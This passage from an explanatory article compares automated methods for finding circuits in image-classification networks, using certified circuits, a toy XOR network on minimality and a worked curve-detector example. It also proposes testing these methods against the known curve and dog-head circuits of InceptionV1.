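| Traffic signs | 48 filters | 28.9 / 29.6 | 27.6% | 100% |
| Handwritten digits | 31 neurons | 12.6 / 15.8 | 19.2% | 100% |
| Aircraft position on a taxiway | 8 filters | 5.8 / 6.8 | 9.5% | 100% |

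Many circuits that matched the network on the starting images stopped matching after tiny changes to the pixels, so agreement on a sample of photographs seems to be weak evidence for a circuit. Adding a few components was enough to prevent these failures.

These circuits set everything outside them to zero, which may never happen in the running network. Hadad and colleagues therefore also proved that the circuit's output on the starting images stays close to the network's when the other components take any values that some picture in the region could produce. On CIFAR-10, the circuits with this guarantee contained an average of 65.6 of the 72 filters, or 91%, so they explain very little about the network.

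The proofs are also slow. Finding a circuit in the 72-filter network took about 50 minutes with proofs and a quarter of a second with the version that checked only the images. InceptionV1 has about 80 times as many channels, and Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that current verifiers are limited for the largest models.

Part of their paper concerns what it means for a circuit to be as small as possible. They use a toy network with two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each 0 or 1. Its six parts compute the values below, and the network outputs 1 if an odd number of those values are 1.

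| Part | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Value | $x_2$ | $x_1$ | $x_1$ | $x_1$ XOR $x_2$ | $x_1$ XOR $x_2$ | 0 |

Parts 2 and 3 cancel, as do parts 4 and 5, so the network outputs $x_2$. A circuit made of parts 1, 2 and 3 also outputs $x_2$. Removing any one of these three parts changes the output, so a search that tests one part at a time would stop there, even though part 1 alone is enough.

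Hadad and colleagues prove that the one-at-a-time search can't get stuck in this way if adding parts to a working circuit never breaks it. They also show how to choose the regions and patched values so that this condition holds. The condition may well fail for class accuracy, since scores in both *Certified Circuits* and the AlexNet study rose and then fell as circuits grew.

### A working subnetwork and a correct explanation

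The methods check different things, and none of them checks quite what the manual studies did.

| Work | Parts of the circuit | What the main test checks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* | Grids of weights | The neuron's responses to sample photographs correlate with the originals |
| Żukowska and colleagues | Edges between attention heads and MLP blocks | The network still names the class when other edges carry activity from the inpainted picture |
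| Anani and colleagues | Channels | Small changes to the photographs don't reverse the vote on a certified channel |
| Hadad and colleagues | Neurons or filters | The circuit's output stays close to the network's for every picture in a small region |
| The curve studies | Named features and the weights between them | A stated algorithm matches the main weights, and detects curves when written by hand |

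A subnetwork can pass any of the automated tests without anyone knowing what algorithm it uses, and people may even infer the wrong one. In the toy network, parts 2 and 4 together also compute $x_2$, since $x_1$ XOR $x_1$ XOR $x_2$ is $x_2$, and neither works without the other. A verifier could prove that this pair matches the network on every possible input, as part 1 does, though the two circuits have no parts in common. Someone who found the pair might conclude that the network compares its two inputs to work out $x_2$, while someone who found part 1 would conclude that it copies $x_2$ directly.

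Conversely, an explanation of the weights can be right even though the subnetwork it describes fails the test. Suppose the understood inputs to a curve detector contribute 100 for a curve and 60 for a straight line, and hundreds of small weights together contribute −70 for every picture. After the ReLU, the neuron outputs 30 for the curve and 0 for the line. If a researcher sets the small weights to zero, the outputs become 100 and 60, so the neuron now fires strongly for lines. The understood weights distinguish curves from lines, but they don't set the level at which the neuron starts to fire. Replacing the small weights' contribution with its average of −70, instead of zero, would restore the original behaviour. Whether the circuit passes can therefore depend on what the researcher substitutes for the parts left out.

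So a researcher needs both kinds of test. Automated pruning could measure the effect of the unexplained small weights in the curve circuit. The researcher would also have to say what the remaining parts of the automatically found circuits detect, and then predict the effect of changing them. Żukowska and colleagues did this to a limited extent for text on photographs.

### Tests against known circuits

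The curve and dog-head circuits would be useful test cases for an automated method because researchers have already described the parts it should find. The three 2026 papers don't include this test because all their experiments use other networks.

*Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* comes closer. The researchers tested a version of Inception, though with randomly chosen neurons, and studied AlexNet's circle detector, conv4:53, in more detail. They drew quarter-circle arcs of different sizes and angles, then pruned the network to preserve the circle detector's response to one arc at a time. A circuit found from one arc also worked for larger and smaller arcs at the same angle but lost the response to arcs at other angles. Circuits for two different angles shared fewer than 10% of their grids.

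This agrees with the manual account of circle detectors in InceptionV1, in which separate curve detectors for each angle feed into a ring and each tolerates a range of sizes. But nobody had worked out conv4:53's circuit by hand beforehand, so the result couldn't be compared with a known circuit.

The same paper describes an experiment that would suit the dog-head circuit well. AlexNet's conv5:9 responds to terriers' faces and to metal cylinders. Pruning for each kind of picture separately produced two circuits that shared much of the first layer and then diverged. Pruning for two random halves of the mixed pictures produced nearly the same circuit twice, so the divergence came from the content of the pictures.

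A researcher could do this for 4b:418, the InceptionV1 neuron that appears to combine left-facing and right-facing heads, using photographs of left-facing dogs and mirrored copies of them. If the network detects the two directions separately, the two circuits should differ in the layers before 4b and contain mirrored pairs of neurons. If 4b:418 just responds to eyes, fur and snouts in any arrangement, the circuits should be mostly the same. Any later-layer grids that remain in both circuits would help show how much of the response comes through the more direct pathways from parts of heads.
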